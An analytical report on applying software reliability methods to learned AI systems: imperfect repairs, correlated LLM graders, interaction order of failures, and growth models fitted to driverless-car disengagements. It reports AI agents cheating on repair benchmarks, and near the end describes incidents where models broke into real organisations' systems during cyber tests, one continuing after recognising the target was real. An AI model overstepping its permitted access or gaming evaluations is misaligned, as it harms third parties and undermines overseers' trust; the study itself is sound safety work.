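Weight updates therefore cannot be relied on to remove faults independently of one another. An update can raise or lower the failure rates of behaviours that nobody meant to change, and developers cannot tell which from the number of failures they have fixed. Earlier test results are evidence about the updated model only where the update did not change its behaviour, and developers have to rerun the tests to find out where that is.

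### Whether the cause is gone

A repair is perfect only if it also works on inputs that testers never tried. Chen and colleagues examined what happens when agents have only one benchmark to guide their repairs. In one run, the agents tried to repair a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in the text it was processing. Their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same weakness, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on the other.

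In a repeat of this experiment with jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, three teams each used a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. Each of these repairs would count as a removed fault in a growth model, although the training had mostly just suppressed the tested cases.

Using several benchmarks helped, but the agents' score was still an imperfect guide. Among the methods for reducing deception, one near the bottom of the ranking slightly improved the model's benchmark scores but made it behave worse than the original model in Petri's conversations. The top-ranked method did no better in those conversations than one from the middle of the ranking.

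Quick repairs of emergent misalignment raise the same doubt. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after only 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. Their model and data differed from those of Wang and colleagues, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it is a good reason to check for differences in answer length before calling a model repaired.

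Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early. In five of the seven cases of misalignment in open models, they found an earlier version of the model that had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task and showed no statistically significant misalignment, though a small effect could have gone undetected. When they used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early version of one large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did about as well as a model trained on secure code, but the early version of another, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained one. They describe a similar weakness in a method by Tan and colleagues. Changing the training data cut misalignment from about 20 to 3 percent, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

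The assumption that a repair removes a fault completely and adds no new ones is less accurate for learned systems, but it still partly holds. Some updates make a failure much less common, even in many situations that the training did not include. Developers can partly measure what a repair missed by testing new kinds of input, and what it broke by repeating old tests. They need a reliability model that allows for partial repairs and new failures, as some models for conventional software already do.

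### Graders that share the model's errors

Repair also depends on someone noticing the failure. Developers often use a second language model to grade answers because people cannot read them all. If the two models learned from similar data, the grader may make the same errors as the model it grades and so miss them.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers in a large test and the grader misses one in ten of them. If it misses them at random, 100 remain after the developers have fixed everything it flagged, and a second round of grading should find about 90 of those. Now suppose the grader catches every ordinary mistake but marks 100 answers that give an outdated dose as correct, because its own information is also outdated. It still misses one in ten, but no number of further rounds will find them. If the developers train the chatbot on the grader's scores, they will also reward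 it for giving the outdated dose.

A grader can be very consistent and still be wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same answers repeatedly, and it gave identical scores 94 percent of the time. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, a model from another company, was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Using graders from different companies can expose some errors, but two graders may agree because they make the same mistake, as separately written programs can.

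Human checks help most if they include answers that the grader approved. Wang and colleagues read samples of the answers their grader had scored as highly misaligned, and confirmed that most were. This check can catch false alarms, but it cannot reveal harmful answers that received low misalignment scores.

In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the repairs, and other copies of it checked the code and looked for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, such as resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher, since the checking copies may accept the same tricks as the copy that proposed the repairs.

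*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this problem could affect whole research programmes. Much of the work of making AI systems safe involves judgements that are hard to check, so AI researchers could make systematic errors that neither they nor the people supervising them notice. The paper warns that people would then be confident in a system whose faults the tests could not detect. It argues for this risk but does not measure an error rate.

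## How many factors trigger failures in learned systems

Most reported failures in conventional software need one or two conditions, and almost none need more than six. An analyst can usually list the conditions behind a web browser failure because the browser's settings and menus already have names. Photographs and paragraphs of text don't come with named conditions, so researchers must decide what counts as a condition before they can check whether neural network failures also need so few.

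### Choosing the factors

The number of factors that trigger a failure in a learned system depends on how its inputs are described. If a car's camera network misses a cyclist in fog at dusk, an engineer who describes scenes by weather, lighting and object would call this a three-way failure. Another engineer, who measures contrast, might call it a two-way failure involving contrast and object, since fog and dusk matter only because they make the cyclist fainter. If the scene is described by its pixels, the failure could depend on thousands of values at once.

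Pixels work badly as factors, even though they are the network's input. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard set of test images, has 784 pixels. With 256 shades of grey, any two pixels have 65,536 combinations of values, so covering every pair would take at least that many images, and most of them would look like noise. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, replaced the pixels with four simple properties, partly to avoid such meaningless combinations.

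A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but that meaning depends on the words around it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" both sound negative but together make the sentence positive. This is a two-way effect if each word counts as a factor, and a one-way effect if the whole phrase counts as one factor. *SPEX* uses words as factors for film reviews, whole sentences for questions about several articles and patches for images, so a three-way effect can involve three words, three sentences or three patches.

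Testers can also describe a prompt by properties such as its language, topic and length. These are easier to interpret, but thousands of different prompts share the same values, and a model may fail on only some of them. The number of factors in a fault then depends on the failure rate that testers count as a trigger. For example, a chatbot might fail on 1 percent of all questions, 3 percent of those in Welsh, 3 percent of long ones and 30 percent of long ones in Welsh. With a threshold of 2 percent, the fault is one-way because Welsh alone is enough to trigger it, but with a threshold of 20 percent it is two-way because the question must be both long and in Welsh.

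Testing each combination once is therefore not enough. A test with one long question in Welsh would miss this fault 70 percent of the time, while a test with ten different ones would miss it 3 percent of the time.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) shows how much judgement describing such failures takes. The researchers tested an in-car assistant running on GPT-5, used a language model to summarise each possible failure, and grouped the summaries automatically. An expert from BMW then reviewed 20 tests per group, and the researchers merged related groups into six types of failure. One example request is to turn off "the ambient light and the reading light in the back right". If the assistant gets this wrong, the cause might be that the request names two lights, that it is unclear whether "back right" applies to both, or the combination of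 the two, and a list of failure types does not show how many of these conditions were necessary.

For systems that take both images and text, the number of factors in a failure depends on what counts as a factor. *VLTest* (2026) is about failures that need an image and a text together. These failures are two-way if the whole image counts as one factor and the whole text as another, but they may involve more factors if each property of the image and text counts separately.

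### Comparing training data with test data

Once testers have chosen the factors, they can apply coverage to data as well as to tests. Cody and colleagues at Virginia Tech and MITRE use the following procedure.

1. Describe every image by the chosen factors, and divide continuous factors into a few ranges.
2. List all combinations of t values that appear in the training data, and make the same list for the test data.
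3. Divide the length of each list by the number of valid combinations to get that data set's t-way coverage.
4. Count the combinations that appear in one list but not in the other.

The last step gives a coverage difference. For two data sets A and B, it is:

difference(B, A) = combinations in B but not in A / combinations in B

Suppose the training photographs show clear days, rainy days and clear nights, and the test photographs show clear days and rainy nights. The training data include rain and darkness separately but never together, so one of the two pairs of values in the test data is new, and the difference is 50 percent.

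Cody and colleagues tried this on rotated MNIST digits. Their factors were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and the image's position on a map divided into 25 regions. They made the map with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them from those numbers. They trained a second network to recognise upright digits, then tested it on 10,000 images at each angle of rotation.

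| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the rotated images | Pairs in the rotated images that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The third column rises steadily as accuracy falls. Cody and colleagues say this refutes Li and colleagues, who had argued that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. But anything that changes steadily with the angle would correlate with accuracy here. A tester would expect the last column, which shows how many combinations the network had never trained on, to matter, but it hardly follows accuracy. It is 7 percent both at 15 degrees, where the network gets 95 percent of images right, and at 75 degrees, where it gets 20 percent right.

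Comparing individual images gives better evidence for the method. Cody and colleagues called an image covered if all six of its pairs of values had appeared in the training data. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49 percent of the covered images and 18 percent of the others. Uncovered images were harder to recognise at every angle, so the method can pick out difficult test cases.

Coverage still missed most of the failures. By my calculation, about three quarters of the errors at 45 degrees were on covered images, which far outnumbered uncovered ones. Rotation caused these errors, but it was not one of the factors. The only factor that changed much with rotation was position on the map, and when Cody and colleagues left it out, the correlation between coverage and errors disappeared. They used only pairs of values, so the experiment cannot show whether the failures needed two or more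 factors.

One of the four factors was the digit's correct label. This label is known when building a test set but not in operation, so the same check cannot be used as a warning there. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) avoids this problem by using only the input features as factors. It uses the difference in coverage between labelled and unlabelled data to choose which examples people should label next.

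### Generating the missing combinations

With a simulator, testers can create combinations that are missing from their data. To test a driving network, they might vary weather, lighting, road type, object, distance and speed, with four values each, which gives 4,096 possible scenes. A covering array needs at least 16 of these scenes to include every pair of values from different factors, and at least 64 to include every triple. The simulator turns each row of the array into a scene. Because the testers know which objects they placed in the scene and where, they can check the network's output without a second model to grade it.

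Testers should make several scenes for each row, with different camera angles and clothing, because a network that detects one cyclist in fog may miss the next. They also need to check some of the results on real roads, because a network could handle simulated fog perfectly and fail in real fog, and increasing t would not reveal that.

Cody and colleagues cite earlier work that used combinatorial methods to test machine-learning components for autonomous driving. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) also lists autonomous vehicles among the uses of coverage. However, *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial methods in deep learning have been used to diversify inputs and increase coverage, not to predict how combinations affect a model's behaviour. If a pairwise array of weather and lighting conditions exposes a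 failure, fog alone may have caused it, and testers have to remove the conditions one at a time to find out.

Khadka, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning*, used covering arrays to generate training data. The team, from the University of Texas at Arlington, Virginia Tech and NIST, wanted to replace sensitive records about people with artificial ones. Their method has four steps:

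1. Train an autoencoder to compress each record into a few numbers and reconstruct it.
2. Divide the range of each number into a few values, chosen to separate the classes as well as possible.
3. Build a covering array from these values.
4. Add a class label to each row and decode it into an artificial record.

They tried the method on four data sets about incomes, credit and travel customers, with four kinds of classifier for each. In 13 of the 16 cases, classifiers trained on their artificial records were more accurate than those trained on records from two standard generators. Several classifiers needed very few records. On the credit-default data, a decision tree trained on 64 artificial records was 77 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for one trained on 24,000 real records.

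For each classifier, they tried orders from two to five and reported the most accurate, which somewhat favours their method in the comparison. Order two was best in five cases, order three in three and order four in eight. Higher orders also produce more records, so this pattern does not show how many factors the classifiers needed.

Their worked example does not separate the interaction orders either. It has four compressed numbers with 7, 7, 4 and 6 values, and they report 1,176 "three-way" rows. But 7 × 7 × 4 × 6 = 1,176, so those rows could be all possible combinations of the four numbers. A three-way array needs only 294 rows.

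Khadka and colleagues also tested directly how many features a prediction needs. They ranked the features by importance and retrained a decision tree using only the top few. They report that, with at most four features, the tree predicted between 78.5 and 83.2 percent of test cases correctly across the four data sets. The income data have 14 features, but the top two were enough to predict 81 percent of cases correctly.

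The paper concludes that interactions among a few features drive most predictions. That is plausible for these data, but a retrained tree can differ from the original, so its accuracy does not show how many features the original used. If one class is much more common than the other, a model that ignored every feature could also get most cases right. The experiment also counts only correct predictions, so it leaves out failures.

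### Which inputs act together inside a model

Researchers can measure interactions more directly by hiding parts of an input and recording how the model's output changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, illustrate the idea with the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. If v is the model's score for that meaning, the interaction between the two words is:

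I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

If the scores are 5, 1, 1 and 0, the interaction is 3, the part of the effect that neither word produces separately. For a larger set of words S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for all its subsets:

I(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R) over every subset R of S

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(R) is the score when only the words in R are visible. Adding up the interactions of all possible sets gives the model's exact score. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, so it is not evidence that the interactions are few or involve few words.

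The evidence that networks have sparse interactions comes from measuring them. In the examples that Qin, Wang and colleagues plot, the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions reproduce the score with little error. But one of their example questions has 13 words and 16,384 possible interactions of the two types they use, so 3 percent is about 490 interactions. There are also proofs of sparsity, but they rest on assumptions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists these, and one is that the network "does not rely on extremely high-order interactions", so such a proof cannot show that high-order interactions are absent.

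Testing every subset of words is impossible for long texts, because 100 words have about 10^30 subsets. *SPEX* instead hides words in patterns designed so that each strong interaction has a recognisable effect on the outputs. It then uses a decoding method from telecommunications to identify the words involved. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, provided that only a few interactions matter.

Kang and colleagues report that the interactions usually involved fewer than five inputs. They therefore set the method's upper limit at about five, so their results provide little evidence about larger interactions. On questions that required facts from several articles, the method recovered more of the sentences people had marked as necessary than competing methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that people had marked a flat set of words, which is hard to compare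 with interactions. It also notes that the method was tested on only a handful of data sets.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for the search about tenfold by using another pattern. In the two tasks they checked, when an interaction among several inputs was strong, the interactions among all but one of those inputs were also strong more than 80 percent of the time. About 200 terms were enough to describe the model's output well.

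A failure with four triggers may still give no partial warning when only three are present. Suppose a model fails only if words A and B are both visible. If each word is hidden at random half the time, the model fails in half the cases where A is visible and in none where A is hidden, so A has an effect on average even though it can't cause a failure alone. In the Fourier calculation that *ProxySPEX* uses, the terms for A, for B and for the pair are all the same size. The pattern that Butler and colleagues found would therefore appear even if each failure needed all its conditions at once.

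The choice of factors also matters inside the network. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps or removes internal features found by a sparse autoencoder and measures how well their separate effects predict their joint effect. It concludes that these features allow comparatively simple descriptions, although adding pairwise interactions improved the predicted ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. An effect that involves many words might therefore involve only one or two of these features.

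### Outputs in general and failures in particular

All these measurements describe how a model produces its outputs, whether right or wrong. A description can be accurate for most outputs and still miss rare failures. *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* check their descriptions on randomly masked inputs, where each word is visible half the time, so eight particular words are all visible in only one input out of 256. An effect that needs all eight contributes about 1/64 as much to the variation in the model's score as an equally strong effect of one word. A description could therefore omit it and still fit almost perfectly.

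Kang and colleagues examined one failure. They gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time. *SPEX* found an interaction of four words that pushed it towards this answer: both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

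This failure has four factors if each word counts as one, but only one if the tester uses "resembles a famous puzzle" as a factor instead. The tester could then look for similar failures with other puzzles. The four words would be little help in finding those, because other puzzles use different words.

### The case for high order

Failures in learned systems may depend on only a few factors at a time, because a model's outputs seem to depend mostly on a limited number of small combinations of factors, at least when the factors are meaningful. The main evidence against applying this to failures is adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. The changes can be too small for a person to notice because they are spread over a very large number of pixels.

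A failure in a learned system can require changes to thousands of inputs even if the inputs do not interact. Suppose a classifier adds up contributions from 10,000 pixels and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. One image scores 50, and an attacker can lower the score by 0.01 per pixel without anyone noticing. The attacker has to change 5,000 pixels to make the classifier miss the sign. No pixel's contribution depends on the other pixels, so a method like *SPEX* would find only first-order effects in the score, but the failure has an interaction order of 5,000. Low-order interactions in a model's score therefore do not guarantee low-order failures.

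*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that adversarial changes mainly affected high-order interactions, both in standard image networks and in those trained to resist such attacks. The order of an interaction is the number of other parts of the image that are visible while two parts interact, not the number of conditions that a failure needs.

Qin, Wang and colleagues found something similar when they made harmless changes to the prompts of 50 open language models. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a correct answer about which animal does not lay eggs into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. High-order interactions, which involve more words, were generally the least stable. Larger models and models with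 further training were less sensitive to prompt changes, but mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable.

If unstable interactions cause failures, the failures that remain in better models should increasingly be ones that depend on many factors at once, much as testing ordinary software leaves the complicated faults. The study does not establish that they cause failures, because most of the strong interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

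The formula may also produce part of the pattern. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 scores. Small, independent shifts in these scores change the interaction about 32 times as much as they change a single score, compared with twice as much for an interaction between two words. Kang and colleagues cite this amplification of noise as a reason to use a different formula.

To find out whether failures in learned systems depend on few or many factors, researchers would need studies similar to the bug-report studies of conventional software. They could collect failures from ordinary use, describe each one by properties chosen beforehand, and change one property at a time. For each change, they would create many new inputs and check whether the failure rate dropped. If most failures depended on one to three properties, and new inputs with the same properties also failed, the interaction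 rule would hold for those properties. If a system failed on one photograph of a cyclist in fog but usually handled new photographs of the same cyclist in the same fog correctly, the failure would depend on details that the properties do not capture.

Researchers should study deliberate attacks separately from failures in ordinary use. An attacker can search for a combination of 5,000 tiny changes that would practically never occur by chance, so ordinary failures could mostly involve a few factors while attacks mostly involve many.

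### Two incidents with several conditions

Failures in AI agents, which can use computers and act over many steps, can also depend on factors beyond the prompt, including permissions, instructions and human supervision. In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests asked the models to break into fictional targets. In general terms, the account identifies these conditions:

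- The test machines had internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about.
- The prompt told the model that it had no internet access and that its environment was a simulation.
- The instructions put no limits on where the model could search.
- The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its released products.
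- Nobody checked all the internet connections beforehand or watched the logs closely enough to notice the problem.
- Real systems within reach had basic security weaknesses.

The factors were partly different when OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a highly capable internal model, reduced safeguards, vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and communication between models through unauthorised channels. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the company's production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Human oversight was also a factor, as OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*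 (2026).

Counting the items in these lists does not show that an incident was a five-way or six-way failure, because investigators wrote the lists after the event and nobody has shown that every condition was necessary. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, which would make their absence a necessary condition. It is less certain about some of the others. Better checks could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and a prompt mentioning internet access might have changed the models' behaviour. The count also depends on whether "insufficient monitoring" is treated as one condition or three.

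Investigators can also list too few factors because they examine too short a period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months before it.

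Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions would be misleading too, because the conditions were not independent. Several occur together by design, since companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and switch off safeguards to see what the models can do. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs also came from the same test scenario.

The model may be another factor. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, since the three incidents differed in scenario as well as model.

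To measure the interaction order, the companies could repeat the tests in a properly sealed copy of the environment and change one condition at a time. They would need many runs for each change. If the failure occurred in one run out of 50 with all the conditions in place, a change that made no difference would still produce 150 runs without a failure about 5 percent of the time.

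## Predicting the failure rate of learned systems after testing

Companies that test driverless cars on public roads in California have to report every disengagement, in which the car leaves its self-driving mode and a person takes over. They also report how many miles their cars drive. Researchers have used these figures to test whether reliability-growth models, which engineers developed for conventional software, can predict how often a learned system will go wrong.

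### Growth models fitted to driverless cars

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). After each disengagement, they used the earlier ones to predict the median distance to the next. The records contained only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random points within each month to get individual distances.

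The Goel-Okumoto model was optimistic, while the Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall models were pessimistic. To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues took the distances within which each model predicted a 10 percent chance of the next disengagement, a 20 percent chance and so on, and checked how often the disengagement actually came within those distances. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the Musa-Okumoto model was the best calibrated.

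They then corrected each model using its own past errors. For example, if 30 percent of past disengagements had occurred within the distance where a model predicted a 10 percent chance of one, its next prediction of 10 percent would be raised to 30 percent. This removed most of the bias, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

Retraining that makes a car slightly better in thousands of situations could produce the same curve as removing faults one at a time, so engineers may not have been removing individual faults even when the model fits well. A good record of predictions is also weak evidence about the newest version of the car. Zhao and colleagues point out that the latest update could have raised the failure rate sharply, and a growth model would continue the old trend until the next failure.

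Since 2018, researchers have also been able to extract the exact dates of disengagements from California's reports. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used these dates to fit growth curves to individual vehicles. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) report in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the curves showed falling disengagement rates for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but no improvement for Zoox.

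*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) still analyses the same two years of driving, which ended in November 2019. California publishes new figures every year (*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, 2025), but the cleaned data set that researchers share stops there. Even the newest analysis is therefore weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

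Pan and colleagues model the expected number of disengagements in month t as:

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

The rate per mile then changes by a factor of e^β each month. The ranges in the table follow from their estimates and standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
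| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were purely random events. Allowing for this makes the range for Waymo's estimated improvement wide enough to include zero, although Hong and colleagues read the same data as a decline in disengagements. Changes in Waymo's routes or fleet could explain the extra variation. Over the two years, Waymo averaged about one disengagement per 12,000 miles. This is close to the prediction of Zhao and colleagues, whose median implies an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles if the distances between disengagements follow an exponential distribution. The two data sets probably overlap, so this is not an independent check.

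### Why a disengagement is not a failure

A car may disengage because its own systems detect a fault or a dangerous situation, or because the driver decides to take over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that imperfect human supervision causes both unnecessary disengagements and missed ones. A nervous driver may take over when the car was about to brake correctly, and an inattentive driver may miss a dangerous manoeuvre that happens to end well, which then goes unrecorded.

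These errors can also create a false trend. Zhao and colleagues note that drivers may trust a car more as it improves, and then become worse at noticing when to intervene. Disengagements could then fall faster than dangerous mistakes. A company that wants a better figure might also work on reducing disengagements instead of making its cars safer.

Deaths are a much clearer measure of failure, but they are too rare to fit a growth curve to. By the standard calculation, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million could be enough if the company was already 90 percent sure, from other evidence, that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. If it was only 10 percent sure, it would need 476 million. All three figures assume that the failure rate stays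 constant, so a company that retrains its cars every month would have to justify counting miles driven before the latest retraining.

### A failure rate that stops falling

Most growth models predict that the failure rate will approach zero if testing and repair continue for long enough. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI systems, because an algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove. They describe a proposal by Bastani and Chen from 1990, which adds a second, independent stream of failures whose rate never falls. If g(t) is the part that repairs can reduce and c is the fixed part, the total failure rate is:

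λ(t) = g(t) + c

For example, a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. Repairing the network will not recover the missing information, and such photographs will keep arriving at the same rate.

The fixed part of the failure rate is hard to detect early in testing. Suppose that g(t) is 10/t failures per hour and c is one failure in 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours of testing, the system fails about once in 91 hours, and c accounts for only 9 percent of the rate. An engineer who attributed all the failures to removable faults would predict one failure in about 9,100 hours after 100,000 hours of testing. The system would actually fail about once in 910 hours, and further testing could never reduce the rate below one failure in 1,000 hours.

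The proposal is plausible, but c is constant only while the system and its inputs stay the same. A better camera would lower c, and a move to a foggier city would raise it. A failure rate can also level off because developers add faults as fast as they remove them.

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) found some evidence of this in seven years of outages at machine-learning services that billions of devices use. Outages became much less common after about 40 months, and the last three years were relatively stable. Simple one-parameter growth models estimated the number of outages poorly, which Yim attributes partly to continual updates that both introduce and remove defects. Staff traced only 2.9 percent of the outages in those three years to machine learning itself, although they assigned a cause to fewer than half. The study is therefore mostly evidence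 about the software and operations around the models.

In a laboratory study that Pan and colleagues summarise, Faddi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small image-classification network while attacking it with altered pictures. Growth models tracked the failures better when they included the strength and mix of the attacks. The network's accuracy could fall and later recover, so a curve that can only rise would not describe it.

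### Repeated sampling without repair

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so testers can give a model the same prompt many times and count the failures without repairing anything. If each try fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in k independent tries is (1 − p)^k. This chance falls exponentially as k grows for every prompt, but the average over prompts with different values of p can fall much more slowly.

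Suppose that p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has an average of a/(a + b) and a density proportional to:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

To find the expected share of prompts that have not failed after k tries, one multiplies the density by (1 − p)^k and adds up over all values of p. The multiplication only changes b to b + k, so the share is a ratio of two beta functions, the constants that make such densities add up to one:

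B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) ≈ C × k^(−a)

The constant C depends on a and b but not on k. The table compares prompts that each fail on 10 percent of tries with prompts whose failure rates vary but average 10 percent, with a = 0.5 and b = 4.5.

| Tries per prompt | Not yet failed, identical prompts | Not yet failed, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 6.5% |
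| 10,000 | practically 0 | 2.1% |

Littlewood's gamma model produces the same kind of slow decline for faults. But here the tested model's overall failure rate stays at 10 percent because nobody repairs anything. The average failure probability falls only among prompts that have not yet failed. After k tries it is a/(a + b + k), which is 1 in 210 when k is 100.

Two earlier research groups had found power laws of this kind, one when language models made repeated attempts at maths problems and the other when attackers made repeated attempts at jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how they arise. They examined the data for 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts, and found that each one followed an exponential curve on its own. They also proved that the average follows k^(−b) if the density of success probabilities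 near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions it must behave this way for the power law to appear. (For a jailbreak, the attacker's success is the model's failure.)

One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Attackers succeeded with every prompt within the permitted number of tries, so there was no long tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

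Testers can use this result to predict the rest of the curve by fitting a distribution to the failure probabilities of individual prompts, including the share of prompts that have never failed. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues got about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic scales. With real data, the prompts that have never failed make the prediction less reliable. If some of them can never fail, the curve will eventually level off, but k tries can't distinguish a failure probability of zero from one far below 1/k.

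Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Part of the increase may come from the added randomness rather than the number of tries.

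Mistakes by an automatic grader can also inflate such figures. If the grader wrongly called one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, it would flag 63 percent of requests at least once even if the model never failed. Olmo's result suggests that the grader raised considerably fewer false alarms than this, at least on Olmo's answers, because a rate of about one in 50,000 would be enough to produce the full 17.9 percent.

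Angell and colleagues reduce the amount of sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They add a quantity to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, then give each harmful answer a weight:

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights over all samples estimates the original model's failure probability. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

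### Forecasting the worst failures in a large deployment

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest test prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a larger deployment will be. They first estimate each prompt's failure probability p, which can be above zero even if the model has never failed on that prompt. They then convert p to a score:

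ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, suggests that for high scores a plot of ln S(ψ) against ψ is often close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores. In the hypothetical example below, −ln p halves each time prompts become ten times rarer.

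| How rare the prompt is | Its failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each might see no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that causes a failure more than a third of the time.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt runs once. This chance can be high even if each prompt rarely causes a failure. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

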